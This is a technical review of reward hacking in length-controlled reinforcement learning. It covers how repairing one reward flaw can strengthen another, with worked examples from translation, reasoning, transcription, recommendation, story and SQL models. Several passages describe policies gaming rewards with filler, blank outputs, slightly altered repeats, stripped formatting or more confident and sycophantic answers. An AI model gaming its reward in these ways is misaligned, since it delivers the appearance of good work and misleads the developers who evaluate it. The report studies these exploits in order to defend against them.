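| Repair | Four references | Talks | Talks, sets swapped |
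|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.981 | 0.958 | 0.952 |
| Don't add one | 0.987 / +0.13 | 0.970 / +0.12 | 0.953 / +0.04 |
| Subtract the score of an output with no matches | 0.986 / +0.17 | 0.975 / +0.14 | 0.967 / +0.30 |
| Add one to the reference length too | 0.988 / +0.20 | 0.987 / +0.04 | 0.991 / +0.65 |
| Both of the previous two | 0.992 / +0.34 | 0.996 / −0.01 | 1.003 / +0.62 |
| Rescale the reference using the previous round's total length | 0.984 / +0.05 | 0.975 / +0.05 | 0.972 / +0.30 |
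| Give long outputs a bonus | 0.992 / +0.36 | 1.024 / −0.71 | 1.033 / −0.05 |
| Rescale and give a bonus | 0.993 / +0.37 | 1.030 / −0.92 | 1.037 / −0.36 |
| Compute BLEU over many sentences | 1.000 / +0.14 | 1.000 / −0.14 | 1.000 / +0.29 |

Different repairs gave the largest gains, which were 0.65 points on the swapped talks and 0.37 with four references. The combination that gained 0.37 lost 0.92 on the talks because it made the translations too long. Nakov and colleagues recommend trying several repairs and choosing the one whose length ratio on the tuning set is closest to 1. The table supports this only loosely, since the repair with a perfect ratio never gave the largest gain. One reason is that the right length can differ between tuning and test sets. On the talks, output that was exactly the right length in tuning was 1.1% too long in the test.

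These gains are also measured in ordinary BLEU, which uses the total length. When Nakov and colleagues averaged sentence scores instead, on all three datasets the original method beat the version tuned on many sentences, so it had succeeded by the measure it was tuned on. No human evaluation tested which translations were better.

Using data from a 2023 competition, Cavalin and colleagues report that averaged sentence scores agree better with human judgements than ordinary BLEU does. They also repeatedly drew random samples of sentences, computed ordinary BLEU on each and averaged the results. That should give nearly the same score as the full test set, yet they report averages of 0.43 and 0.29. Something besides the averaging probably differed between the two calculations, so the comparison with human judgements may also be unreliable.

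### Choosing where to measure length

A length rule should apply at the level where a wrong length does harm. Extra words in one sentence don't help a reader who is missing another, so translation needs a length check on each sentence. Most of the penalties in earlier sections compare each output with its own target, so a long output can't make up for a short one. Extra text in one part of an output can still make up for missing text in another part. For example, a transcription that skips a table and repeats a paragraph of the same size has the right total length, just as BLEU's test set did.

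Computing budgets often concern total length, and two recent training methods deliberately use an average. *LACONIC* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on mathematics with an average budget of 2,000 tokens. Each response over the budget is penalized in proportion to the excess. After each batch, the penalty's weight rises if the average length was above the budget and falls if it was below. Short responses can therefore reduce the penalty on long ones by helping to lower the weight, and at a weight of zero, long responses are not penalized at all.

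With this freedom, the model wrote more on harder problems. It averaged 1,556 tokens on MATH and 3,976 on the much harder AIME, where it solved 34.8% of problems. Liu and colleagues also tested Aggarwal and Welleck's exact-length method, which averaged between 3,734 and 4,138 tokens on each of the four test sets and solved 22.0% of AIME problems. The methods differ in other ways, so the averaging may not explain the whole gap.

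Liu and colleagues first considered a simpler penalty, proportional to $L - B$, where $L$ is the response's length and $B$ the budget. If the budget is 2,000 tokens, a response of 1,000 gains what one of 3,000 loses, so the total penalty depends only on the average length. In their trial, this penalty made outputs extremely short early in training. Their fix gives no credit for being under the budget, so it resembles Chiang and colleagues' strict penalty in reverse. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *LEASH*, made the same change for the same reason. They had originally limited the average length because a limit on every response is hard to enforce directly in reinforcement learning.

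A model that meets an average length target in training can miss it in testing. The *LACONIC* model averaged 2,462 tokens across its four test sets, 23% over its budget, and the smaller *LEASH* model averaged 5,873 tokens on four mathematics tests, against a target of 4,000. Harder test problems are a likely cause. The length limit may also matter for *LACONIC*, since it rose from about 4,000 tokens in training to 32,000 in testing.

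## Why would closing one exploit open or strengthen another?

Closing one exploit can strengthen another if the two compete for a limited resource, if they are correlated, or if the training method magnifies the remaining differences. But some repairs leave the other exploits unchanged.

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a chat model with a length penalty, and its answers got shorter but also more confident and less accurate. They call this "bias substitution" and say the penalty redirects optimisation pressure onto other features. Their mathematics doesn't show that a fixed amount of pressure has to go somewhere, though their wording suggests it.

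### Competing for a limited resource

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied this problem in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). In their model, an employer wants several things done but can measure only some of them. For example, a teacher paid for test scores may neglect students' curiosity and creative thinking. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites this work as related to specifying rewards for AI.

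With two tasks, the agent chooses efforts $t_1$ and $t_2$ at a private cost $C(t_1,t_2)$, and the employer gets a benefit $B(t_1,t_2)$. The employer has a noisy measure of the first task only and pays $p$ for each unit of it. The agent dislikes risk and will do some work without a bonus. The best bonus is then

$$p = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r v\,(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22})}$$

The subscripts denote derivatives, so $B_1$ is the value of a little more effort on the first task. $C_{12}$ measures how strongly work on one task raises the cost of extra work on the other, $r$ is the agent's dislike of risk, and $v$ is the variance of the noise. If the tasks compete, $C_{12}$ is positive and the best bonus for the first task is lower, because paying for that task draws effort away from the second.

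In an invented example, an agent puts effort $t_1$ and $t_2$ into two tasks, and the benefit is $t_1 t_2$, so both tasks are needed. The cost is $\tfrac12 t_1^2+\tfrac12 t_2^2+\tfrac12 t_1t_2-1.5(t_1+t_2)$ when the tasks compete and $\tfrac12 t_1^2+\tfrac12 t_2^2-(t_1+t_2)$ when they don't. Without a bonus, the agent puts one unit of effort into each task in both cases.

| Bonus for task 1 | Efforts, tasks compete | Benefit | Efforts, tasks don't compete | Benefit |
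|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 and 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.0 and 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 1.4 and 0.8 | 1.12 | 1.3 and 1.0 | 1.30 |
| 0.6 | 1.8 and 0.6 | 1.08 | 1.6 and 1.0 | 1.60 |
| 1.2 | 2.6 and 0.2 | 0.52 | 2.2 and 1.0 | 2.20 |

With a noiseless measure, the best bonus is about 0.21 if the tasks compete and 1.00 if they don't.

Conversely, lowering the bonus for one task moves effort to the task that competes with it. If a penalty reduces the reward for padding, the freed effort could go into another exploit, but it could equally go into honest work.

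*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a more pessimistic result about rewards that leave something out. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but limited resources prevent all of them from rising forever. A machine maximises a reward that includes only some of these attributes. If the process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the machine could lower it further and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the reward.

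This isn't always bad for the person. The proof of harm also assumes that pushing the world far enough in any direction eventually becomes impossible or undesirable, and that at least one attribute missing from the reward can fall very low. Under these assumptions, no fixed reward that omits an attribute is safe to maximise indefinitely.

Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes. In a smaller version with two, suppose utility is $x+y$, the resource limit is $x^2+y^2\le 100$, and the reward counts only $x$. Starting from 5 and 5, the machine can first use spare resources to raise $x$ to 8.66, which lifts utility from 10 to 13.66. After that it can raise $x$ only by cutting $y$, until $x$ is 10, $y$ is 0 and utility is back to 10. If $y$ could not fall below 3, utility would end at 12.54, still well above the start.

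A length target can give a model a new reason to leave out caveats. Suppose a recall-based score counts facts and ignores caveats. Without a length limit, adding a caveat doesn't lower the score. Under a strict 100-word target, a ten-word caveat takes the place of ten words that could have raised it. Lamparth and colleagues similarly suggest that penalising length discourages hedging, which would make answers sound more confident.

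### Correlation with length

Two features can also move together without competing for anything. Lamparth and colleagues show this in a simple model with three features of an output: its length, another misleading feature such as confidence, and its true quality. The reward is

$$a \times \text{length} + b \times \text{confidence} + w \times \text{quality}$$

The true reward is only the last term. In the outputs of the reference policy, which is the model before training, the three features are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Length has covariance $\rho$ with confidence and $\sigma$ with quality. Confidence and quality are uncorrelated.

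Training maximises the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL penalty. The best policy multiplies the reference probability of each output by a factor proportional to $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$. For a normal distribution and a linear reward, this shifts the averages and leaves the spread unchanged:

$$\text{average confidence} = \frac{\rho a + b}{\beta}, \qquad \text{average quality} = \frac{\sigma a + w}{\beta}$$

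Setting the length weight $a$ to zero shifts confidence by $-\rho a/\beta$ and the true reward, which is $w$ times quality, by $-\sigma a w/\beta$. The table uses $a = b = w = \beta = 1$.

| $\rho$ | $\sigma$ | Confidence, before and after | Quality, before and after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5, 1.0 | 1.3, 1.0 | Harmful substitution |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.5, 1.0 | 1.0, 1.0 | Substitution without harm to quality |
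| −0.5 | −0.3 | 0.5, 1.0 | 0.7, 1.0 | Quality improves despite the shift |
| 0 | 0.3 | 1.0, 1.0 | 1.3, 1.0 | Quality falls without substitution |
| 0 | −0.3 | 1.0, 1.0 | 0.7, 1.0 | Clean success |

When $\rho$ is zero, confidence doesn't change, so closing one exploit doesn't necessarily strengthen another. If $\rho$ were +0.5, removing the length weight would reduce confidence from 1.5 to 1.0.

Confidence is 1.0 after the repair in every row because its weight $b$ never changes. When $\rho$ is negative, longer outputs are less confident, so rewarding length had lowered confidence, and the repair removes that effect. In this model at least, no optimization pressure moves from length to confidence.

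A length-matching penalty isn't linear, but a small extension that isn't in the paper covers it. A term that depends only on length can't change how the other features are distributed among outputs of the same length. In this model, average confidence therefore changes by $\rho$ times the change in average length, whatever the penalty's shape. If $\rho$ is −0.5 and the penalty shortens outputs by one standard deviation on average, average confidence rises by half a standard deviation. If average length was already on target and the penalty only narrows the spread, average confidence doesn't change.

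The side effects depend on how features correlate in the reference policy's own outputs. If length varies independently of confidence and quality there, both shifts are zero, even if the features are strongly correlated in the dataset used to test the reward. Developers who measure correlations only in human preference data could therefore expect a side effect that doesn't occur or fail to anticipate a real one.

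Real outputs have such correlations, but the predicted shift doesn't always show up. Lamparth and colleagues collected 14,375 replies from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a dispute. Replies that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter, after accounting for the model and the prompt. By the simple formula, a length penalty should therefore make a model more sycophantic. Their length-penalised runs showed no significant change in sycophancy, though it was measured differently in those runs. Real rewards also aren't linear, and training may stop long before it reaches the best policy.

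### Magnifying what is left

Group-relative training can strengthen an exploit unrelated to length. Once all outputs have the same length, the standard deviation of the group's rewards shrinks, so dividing by it magnifies the remaining differences. This calculation is original to this report, and none of the training runs described so far isolates the effect.

Suppose four outputs have the same content score. The reward adds 0.30 for a good length and, through a flaw, 0.02 for a confident tone.

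| Output | Advantage when two miss the target | Advantage when all hit the target |
|---|---|---|
| Confident, on target from the start | +1.06 | +1.00 |
| Cautious, on target from the start | +0.93 | −1.00 |
| Confident, off target at first | −0.93 | +1.00 |
| Cautious, off target at first | −1.06 | −1.00 |

At first, a confident tone is worth an extra 0.13 in advantage. After the lengths converge it is worth 2.00, about 15 times as much, although the flaw in the reward is still only 0.02. If $s_{\text{len}}$ is the standard deviation due to length and $s_{\text{rest}}$ the standard deviation due to everything else, and the two are uncorrelated, the remaining differences grow by a factor of

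$$\sqrt{1 + \frac{s_{\text{len}}^2}{s_{\text{rest}}^2}}$$

Here $s_{\text{len}}$ is 0.15 and $s_{\text{rest}}$ is 0.01. The effect is large only when the content scores are nearly tied, as in the groups where length alone had decided the advantages. Suppose instead that two of the four outputs were correct, and that correctness was worth 1 point and unrelated to length or tone. A confident tone would then be worth about 0.04 both before and after the length penalty was added.

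Lamparth and colleagues describe a related effect in other forms of reinforcement learning. Dividing all rewards by their standard deviation is equivalent to multiplying the strength of the KL penalty by that standard deviation. A repair that makes rewards less varied therefore weakens the penalty and lets the policy move further from the reference policy.

This can be added to their linear model. Let all the features be uncorrelated, with $a=2$ and $b=w=\beta=1$. The standard deviation of the reward is 2.45 with the length weight and 1.41 without it. If training divides the reward by its standard deviation, removing the length weight raises average confidence from 0.41 to 0.71. This is the closest case to pressure moving from length to confidence, since confidence rises even though it is uncorrelated with length. But quality rises by the same amount, because dividing by a smaller number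 magnifies differences in quality as much as differences in confidence.

### The case against repairing one flaw at a time

The writer and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls a more general version of this problem the "nearest unblocked strategy". If a system's highest-scoring plan is harmful and designers penalise it, the next best may be a very similar plan that just avoids the penalty. The slightly altered copies that the *LongWriter-Zero* model inserted despite penalties on repetition are a mild example. This requires none of the three mechanisms above, because the altered copies were always available and only had to become the highest-scoring option.

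Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* when a proxy reward would be immune to such problems. They call a proxy ungameable if no change of policy can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. The condition turns out to be very strict, as a transcription example shows:

| Output | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Full page | 1.0 | 1.0 |
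| Half a page | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Blank | 0 | 0 |

The proxy ranks the three outputs correctly, but it can still be gamed. A policy that writes the full page 70% of the time and leaves it blank otherwise averages 0.7 in both proxy and true reward. A policy that always writes half a page gets 0.8 from the proxy but only 0.5 in true reward, so switching to it from the first policy raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. With the other two values fixed, the proxy is ungameable only if it gives half a page exactly 0.5.

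Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if a policy can mix its outputs in any proportions and the true reward isn't constant, an ungameable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same score. By this definition, a reward with nine of its ten flaws fixed is still gameable. They also show that other ungameable proxies exist when only a finite set of policies is possible. The proxy in the table would be one of them if a policy had to produce the same kind of output every time.

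The best-known experimental evidence comes from image classification. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right label in training but not in later use, such as the background behind a bird. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) tested classifiers on images with several shortcuts and found that reducing reliance on one increased reliance on others. They also found that a single overlooked shortcut, watermarks, lowered a standard classifier's accuracy from 76.1% on ordinary images to 49.4% on their watermarked version. A survey, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), adds that the shortcuts a model comes to rely on instead may be ones nobody knows about.

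*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) gives an explanation similar to the correlation model. In its linear theory, a classifier adds up evidence from the object and from each shortcut. A shortcut that happens to point the right way can offset a misleading one, and repairing the helpful shortcut removes this accidental support. In an invented example, the object has a weight of 2.0, the background 2.5 and a watermark 1.5, and the classifier is right when the total is positive.

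| Images where | No repair | Watermark repaired | Background repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the background misleads | +1.0 | −0.5 | +3.5 |
| Only the watermark misleads | +3.0 | +4.5 | +0.5 |
| Both mislead | −2.0 | −0.5 | +0.5 |

Repairing the watermark makes the classifier fail on images where only the background is misleading. The background's weight is still 2.5, even though the classifier now appears to rely on it more.

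Alavi found the same pattern in photographs of birds placed on land or water scenes, some with a watermark. Training against the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background was misleading. In another test with eight artificial shortcuts, correcting for four of them cut accuracy by 42 points on images where only the others were misleading.

In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) conclude that "static benchmarks and ad-hoc patches are insufficient". They argue that a reward compresses many qualities into one number, so very different behaviours can get the same score. A patch gives different scores to some of these behaviours but leaves others tied. This plausibly explains why exploits keep turning up, though it doesn't show that the next one must be as harmful as the last.

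### When repairs are enough

The transcription example also shows the limits of the formal argument. A proxy is "gameable" if some change would increase it while reducing quality, but training may never make that change. If a model can write the full page every time, maximising the proxy leads it to do so, because nothing else earns 1.0.

The same is true of shortcuts. In Alavi's theory, the classifier gets every combination right once the object's weight exceeds the total weight of the unrepaired shortcuts. In the example, repairing the background is enough, because the object's weight of 2.0 exceeds the watermark's 1.5. Repairing only the watermark isn't enough, because the background's weight is 2.5. Developers can therefore leave small shortcuts alone, provided they repair the largest first and know how large the rest are.

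In this theory, a repair never lowers accuracy on the worst combination of shortcuts, even when it lowers accuracy on other combinations. In the bird photographs, accuracy on the worst combination was 66.5% without repairs, 85.8% after training against the watermark, 93.4% after training against the background and 98.2% after both. Li, Evtimov and colleagues also report that their own method reduces several shortcuts without amplifying others.

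These results are encouraging, but a classifier has no influence over which images it receives, while training can shift a policy's outputs towards the cases that a repair made worse. A modest loss in performance on an uncommon kind of image could therefore correspond to a serious exploit if training made the equivalent kind of output common.

Limiting optimisation helps more in some models than in others. In the two-attribute example of limited resources, utility rises before it falls, so stopping early keeps most of the benefit. In the linear model of correlation, doubling the KL penalty halves every shift but doesn't change its direction, so a repair that lowers quality would still lower it.

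Repeatedly repairing a reward is guaranteed to help under certain conditions. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell extend their model so that the person can update the reward at regular intervals, each time rewarding the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they use. If the machine wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with the updates, every step improves the person's utility until the most important attributes matter equally.

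This differs from the usual practice of patching an exploit after someone notices it, because the person in the model can see every attribute, including the ones the reward omits, and knows how much each matters. A developer who tracks only length and the training score knows much less. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that a machine that holds every omitted attribute constant does no such harm, but they acknowledge that doing so is hard when the attributes are numerous and unknown.

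Whether to fix exploits one at a time therefore depends on the particular system. The objection to doing so holds only if another harmful exploit exists, it scores higher than the best honest output the policy can produce, and the policy can find it during training. Fixing them one at a time is justified only if the remaining exploits score lower than honest work or do little harm, and someone would notice if this changed.

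The average reward for honest work depends on how often the model succeeds as well as on the reward function. In the transcription example, always writing half a page scores 0.8. A model that completes the page 90% of the time and leaves it blank otherwise averages 0.9, so stopping halfway would lower its score. A model that completes it only 70% of the time averages 0.7 and would score higher by stopping halfway.

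## Which designs hold up better, and what do they still miss?

The safest designs give no reward for reaching a given length. Length can only reduce the content score, so an empty text gains nothing by being long enough. These designs still have every flaw of the content score itself. Only one of the five projects below compared several length rules on the same starting model.

### The gate in OCRia-1

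OCRia-1, the transcription model of Rangapur and colleagues, has the most detailed defence. Its length gate reduces content credit when output is too long, too short or repetitive. Long output keeps full credit up to about 1.5 times the reference length and gets none from about four times. The factor for short output never falls below 0.3.

Of the reward's 22 scores, the gate multiplies only the seven that cover text, tables and chart values. The other 15, such as those for formatting and reading order, are ungated. One of these rewards a clean ending, which a blank output can earn, but this matters little because every properly finished transcription earns it too.

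Rangapur and colleagues avoid subtracting a penalty for short output because an empty page could then score higher than half a page. They don't show the calculation. The capped penalty suggested earlier is one possible cause. Another is that the program returns zero when it has no text to compare, so the empty page receives no penalty.

Suppose half a page earns 0.20 for content and loses 0.10 for an unfinished table, while a blank page earns 0. A shortfall penalty of 0.15 would lower the half page's total to −0.05, below a blank page that escaped the penalty. The gate instead multiplies the content credit by 0.97, which leaves the half page with a total of about 0.09. Multiplying can't make positive content credit negative, and the gate's floor of 0.3 means that even a short start earns some content credit.

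The gate can still make filler worthwhile. One of the seven scores, edit similarity, takes the fewest single-character changes that turn the output into the reference, divides by the length of the longer text and subtracts the result from 1. Filler doesn't lower this score until the output is as long as the reference, because replacing a wrong character takes one change, the same as adding a missing one.

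The table applies the gate to this score for a 3,000-character page. It assumes that the model transcribes the first part perfectly, that the filler doesn't repeat itself and that none of it matches by chance.

| Share of the page transcribed | Credit if the model stops there | Credit if it adds filler to full length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 25% | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.49 | 0.50 |

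Filler barely raises the credit for a half-finished page, but it more than triples the credit for a page the model can hardly read. The model would get the whole gain by adding filler only until the text reaches about half the page's length. Longer text also lifts the gate on the table scores, which presumably ignore prose outside the tables. Rangapur and colleagues don't report this behaviour, and other parts of the reward may discourage it.

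The reference length can also be wrong. For half of the pages used in reinforcement learning, a teacher model wrote the reference from the page image alone. If the teacher skipped a paragraph, a complete transcription would look too long. The gate's tolerance is probably wide enough to allow for most such errors, which is a good reason for leniency.

Some truncation is unrelated to the reward. Output from a 4-billion-parameter model from the project ended abnormally on 6 of 13 benchmark pages with more than 1,000 table cells, compared with 1 of 490 pages with smaller tables. The typical reference for the largest tables has about 24,000 tokens, which nearly fills the output limit.

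### Testing a reward on constructed answers

Before training, Rangapur and colleagues run every reward term on answers that they have constructed for the purpose. This produced three rules:

- A term with nothing to compare must return zero. When such terms returned a fixed middle score instead, an empty answer got a quarter of the total.
- A check on order must require content, because an empty sequence is trivially in order.
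- A check on counts or labels must require correct placement. Otherwise an answer can score well with every element in the wrong place.

They applied similar reasoning to unfinished tables. If the penalty covered only tables that the output opens but never closes, a model could avoid it by leaving the table out. Their penalty therefore also applies when the output has far fewer table rows than the reference.

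These tests take little compute because they need no training run. They can show that a reward ranks a blank above half a page, or a reshuffled table above a correct one. But they cover only the bad answers that someone thought to write, and a policy in training can produce others. The filler in the table above would be worth adding.

### When the penalties take over

Twelve of the reward's 34 components are penalties. They cover excess length and repetition, as well as faults such as merged tables, unfinished tables and duplicated content. The duplication penalty can catch an output that repeats a paragraph to make up for a skipped table.

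Another penalty applies when the output has more bold, italic or other styling than the page, which closes the loophole in the recall-only formatting tests. In one training run, the policy avoided this penalty by dropping all formatting, so its formatting score collapsed and its overall score fell.

The cause was a method that rescaled each reward component by its standard deviation across the twelve transcriptions sampled per page, then added the components together. If eleven transcriptions have no excess styling and one gets a penalty of 0.05, that one ends up about 3.3 standard deviations from the mean, and it would end up just as far away with a penalty of 0.005. A minor styling fault can then count as much as a large difference in text quality, and the surest way to avoid the penalty is to leave out all styling.

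A one-sided length penalty could cause the same problem under this kind of rescaling. The penalty is zero for most outputs, so the few that exceed the limit would stand out even if they exceeded it only slightly.

Ordinary weights also caused problems in another run, where the formatting term became the largest influence on the ranking within ten steps, the table term lost half its influence, and table scores got worse. The formatting term varied more between outputs, and terms that vary more have more influence in group-relative training.

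The final model therefore uses hand-tuned weights with an automatic safeguard. The developers group the components into 16 panels and track how much each panel's score varies within groups. If the average standard deviation falls below 0.05, the panel's weight shrinks in proportion, down to a minimum of 30% of its original value. This counteracts the magnification of tiny flaws described earlier but can't prevent it entirely, because the average covers all the groups in a training step and the scores within a single group can still be nearly tied.

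The finished model averages 0.87 over four kinds of content on ParseBench, a test of business documents, against 0.75 for the next-best system. But the reward includes ParseBench's own table metric and the pass rate from another of the benchmarks, so these results aren't fully independent. PulseBench-Tab is a better check because its metric isn't among the listed reward terms, and the model's lead there is smaller, at 0.84 to 0.82. The other systems also differ in data and training, so these comparisons don't show how much the gate contributed.

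### A budget taken from good answers

*RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that predicts what a shopper will search for next, based on past clicks, purchases and other behaviour. In training, the model writes its reasoning and then a single search query. The length rules apply only to the reasoning.

The report argues against exact length targets because a model can fill the budget with repetition. It doesn't test this claim, since none of its reward designs has an exact target. The claim is plausible because *LongWriter-Zero* reports slightly altered copies under a target range. But the mathematics models in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* mostly improved under a length target, so repetition isn't inevitable.

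The full design works in four steps:

1. The model writes several outputs for the same input. A program scores each query for agreement with the recorded query, support in the shopper's behaviour, and a language model's judgement. The judge doesn't see how long the reasoning was.
2. Outputs that score above a threshold and pass basic checks qualify for a length comparison. If fewer than two qualify, or their lengths hardly differ, there is no length pressure.
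3. The budget $B$ is a low quantile of the qualifying lengths, so it is close to the shorter acceptable outputs for that input.
4. A qualifying output of length $L$ has an excess cost of $C = \max(0, L-B)/B$, up to a cap. Its quality score $Q$ becomes $Q\,e^{-\lambda C}$, where the weight $\lambda$ rises or falls during training depending on how much the outputs exceed their budgets.

In an invented example, the threshold is 0.60, the budget is 16 tokens and $\lambda$ is 0.5:

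| Reasoning tokens | Quality | Qualifies? | Reward after the length cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | no | 0.40 |
| 12 | 0.75 | yes | 0.75 |
| 24 | 0.80 | yes | 0.62 |
| 48 | 0.85 | yes | 0.31 |

The best query now scores below the worst one because its reasoning was long. The design prevents this by setting a minimum reward for qualifying outputs, which could be 0.60 here. It also weakens the length penalty when it would otherwise rank a clearly worse output above a better one.

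Under this rule, padding leaves the reward unchanged below the budget and lowers it above the budget. However, the rule doesn't penalize padding on inputs where fewer than two outputs qualify. The budget also rises, up to a fixed maximum, if all the acceptable outputs for an input are padded.

The developers trained six versions from the same starting model. "Failures" are outputs that break a basic rule, for example by giving no query or more than one.

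| Reward | Quality | Failures | Outputs with written reasoning | Median reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 65.5% | 8.5% | 92.0% | 52 |
| Quality only | 73.2% | 3.6% | 97.0% | 62 |
| Length penalty without a quality gate | 64.8% | 10.5% | 0.2% | 0 |
| Quality gate and fixed one-sided budget | 74.0% | 3.0% | 97.4% | 42 |
| Budget set for each input | 75.2% | 2.7% | 97.0% | 24 |
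| Adjustable weight | 75.7% | 2.6% | 97.6% | 20 |
| Multiplied, with rank protection | 78.6% | 1.6% | 98.5% | 14 |

The ungated penalty removed the reasoning almost completely. Early in training, that version looked successful, with 72.8% quality and a median of 6 tokens, so anyone who stopped the run then would have missed the later decline.

The expression score also did not reflect the damage. The ungated version scored higher on expression than the version trained on quality alone (0.81 against 0.76), although the score for grounding in the shopper's behaviour fell from 0.76 to 0.39. The queries still read well but no longer fitted the shopper. This is a strong reason to measure separate features after training, not just an overall impression.

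*RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* credits the recovery in the next version to the quality gate. That version also replaced the old penalty with a one-sided budget, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The later versions are more informative, because setting the budget for each input cut the median length from 42 to 24 tokens while quality rose slightly.

The quality figures come from the evaluator used in the reward, so they aren't independent. From the quality-only version to the final one, the judge's combined score rose by 16.6 points, but overall quality, which also counts agreement with the recorded query, rose by only 5.4. The gains may therefore be mostly in features the judge scores highly. The report describes human checks of the judge but gives no figures from them.

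### Three simpler rewards

The blank-answer test is just as useful for simpler designs. *ACE-RL* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) deals with long writing to order. *POLARIS* (Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues, 2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to write stories, and *ACE-SQL* (Chen, Jian and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to turn questions into database queries. The table gives the reward for two worthless outputs, calculated from the published formulas. The POLARIS figures assume a 2,000-word request.

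| Design | Blank output | Acceptable length, no useful content |
|---|---|---|
| ACE-RL | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| POLARIS | −0.27 | the judge's score, possibly negative |
| ACE-SQL | 0 | 0 |

ACE-RL averages a length reward with a checklist score. The length reward is 1 when the text is within 20% of the target length. Outside that range, it falls as $e^{-0.5(\delta-0.2)}$, where $\delta$ is the gap as a share of the target. A text within that range therefore gets half the maximum reward even if it meets none of the checklist requirements.

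The incentive to add filler is smaller than this suggests. A text at half the target length that meets 60% of its checklist scores 0.73. Adding filler until it reaches 80% of the target length raises the score to 0.80, which is about three quarters of the gain from meeting one more item on an average checklist. A model would therefore gain more by meeting another item, but if it can't, adding filler still raises its score.

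Chen and colleagues did use outside measures of quality. On WritingBench, where a separately trained critic scores the writing, their 7-billion-parameter model rose from 57.0 to 78.6, compared with 70.3 for training with a general-purpose judge. Human raters also preferred a smaller model's outputs after this kind of training to its outputs before. These results support the checklist, but they don't show what the length reward contributed.

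POLARIS uses a tolerance band around the target length and gives no bonus for being inside it. The band runs from 15% below the target to 25% above it, but always extends at least 350 words below and 600 above, so a 1,000-word request allows anything from 650 to 1,600. An output with fewer than 150 words, or almost no visible characters, gets a separate blank penalty and no credit for quality. Severe repetition or a very large length error also removes the quality credit.

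The developers added a further length factor because they saw inflated scores for shorter stories. Their judge subtracts points for faults, and a shorter story has fewer sentences that could contain them. This is one of the clearer reports of a reward favouring short outputs. Stronger length penalties often destabilised training, so the developers instead multiplied the total by the square root of the ratio of output length to target length, with a minimum of 0.15.

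That factor shrinks losses as well as gains, so the blank's penalties of 1.8 become a loss of only 0.27. A full-length story that the judge rates below about −29 on its scale would score worse than a blank. The policy probably seldom met this case, because the starting model's stories averaged 35 at the lengths used in training, although with a different judge. A much weaker starting model might meet it more often.

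The formula also has no upper limit, so a good 2,600-word story earns 14% more than an equally good one of 2,000 words. The trained model doesn't seem to have exploited this. Its stories averaged 99% of the requested length for requests of up to 4,000 words, and only 72% for requests of 8,000 to 12,000 words, which were longer than any in training.

Rajendhran and colleagues have the best independent evidence of quality in this group. They used different language models as judges in training and in most of the evaluation, and two people rated outputs one at a time without knowing which model wrote them. In comparisons of these ratings, the trained model beat the starting model 67.5% of the time, counting ties as half (95% confidence interval: 55% to 80%). However, the two raters agreed only moderately, and the researchers didn't train a version without the length rules.

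ACE-SQL closes the filler exploit most completely. If the generated query returns the right result, the reward is 1 for an output of up to 512 tokens, then falls linearly to 0.5 at 2,048. A wrong query gets zero at any length. Shrinking the output below 512 tokens adds no reward, whereas Lee and colleagues' experiments included a brevity bonus.

The model answered 65.3% of questions correctly on BIRD, a benchmark of realistic databases, using an average of 930 output tokens. Chen and colleagues report that it outperformed two other trained systems that used 2.2 and 3.3 times as many tokens. These comparisons are between whole systems, so they don't isolate the effect of the length penalty.

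This protection depends on a program that can tell whether an answer is right, and even then a wrong query can return the right rows by accident. Transcription has no such clean test, because almost every transcript of a long page contains some error, and an all-or-nothing score would bring back the problem partial credit was meant to solve.
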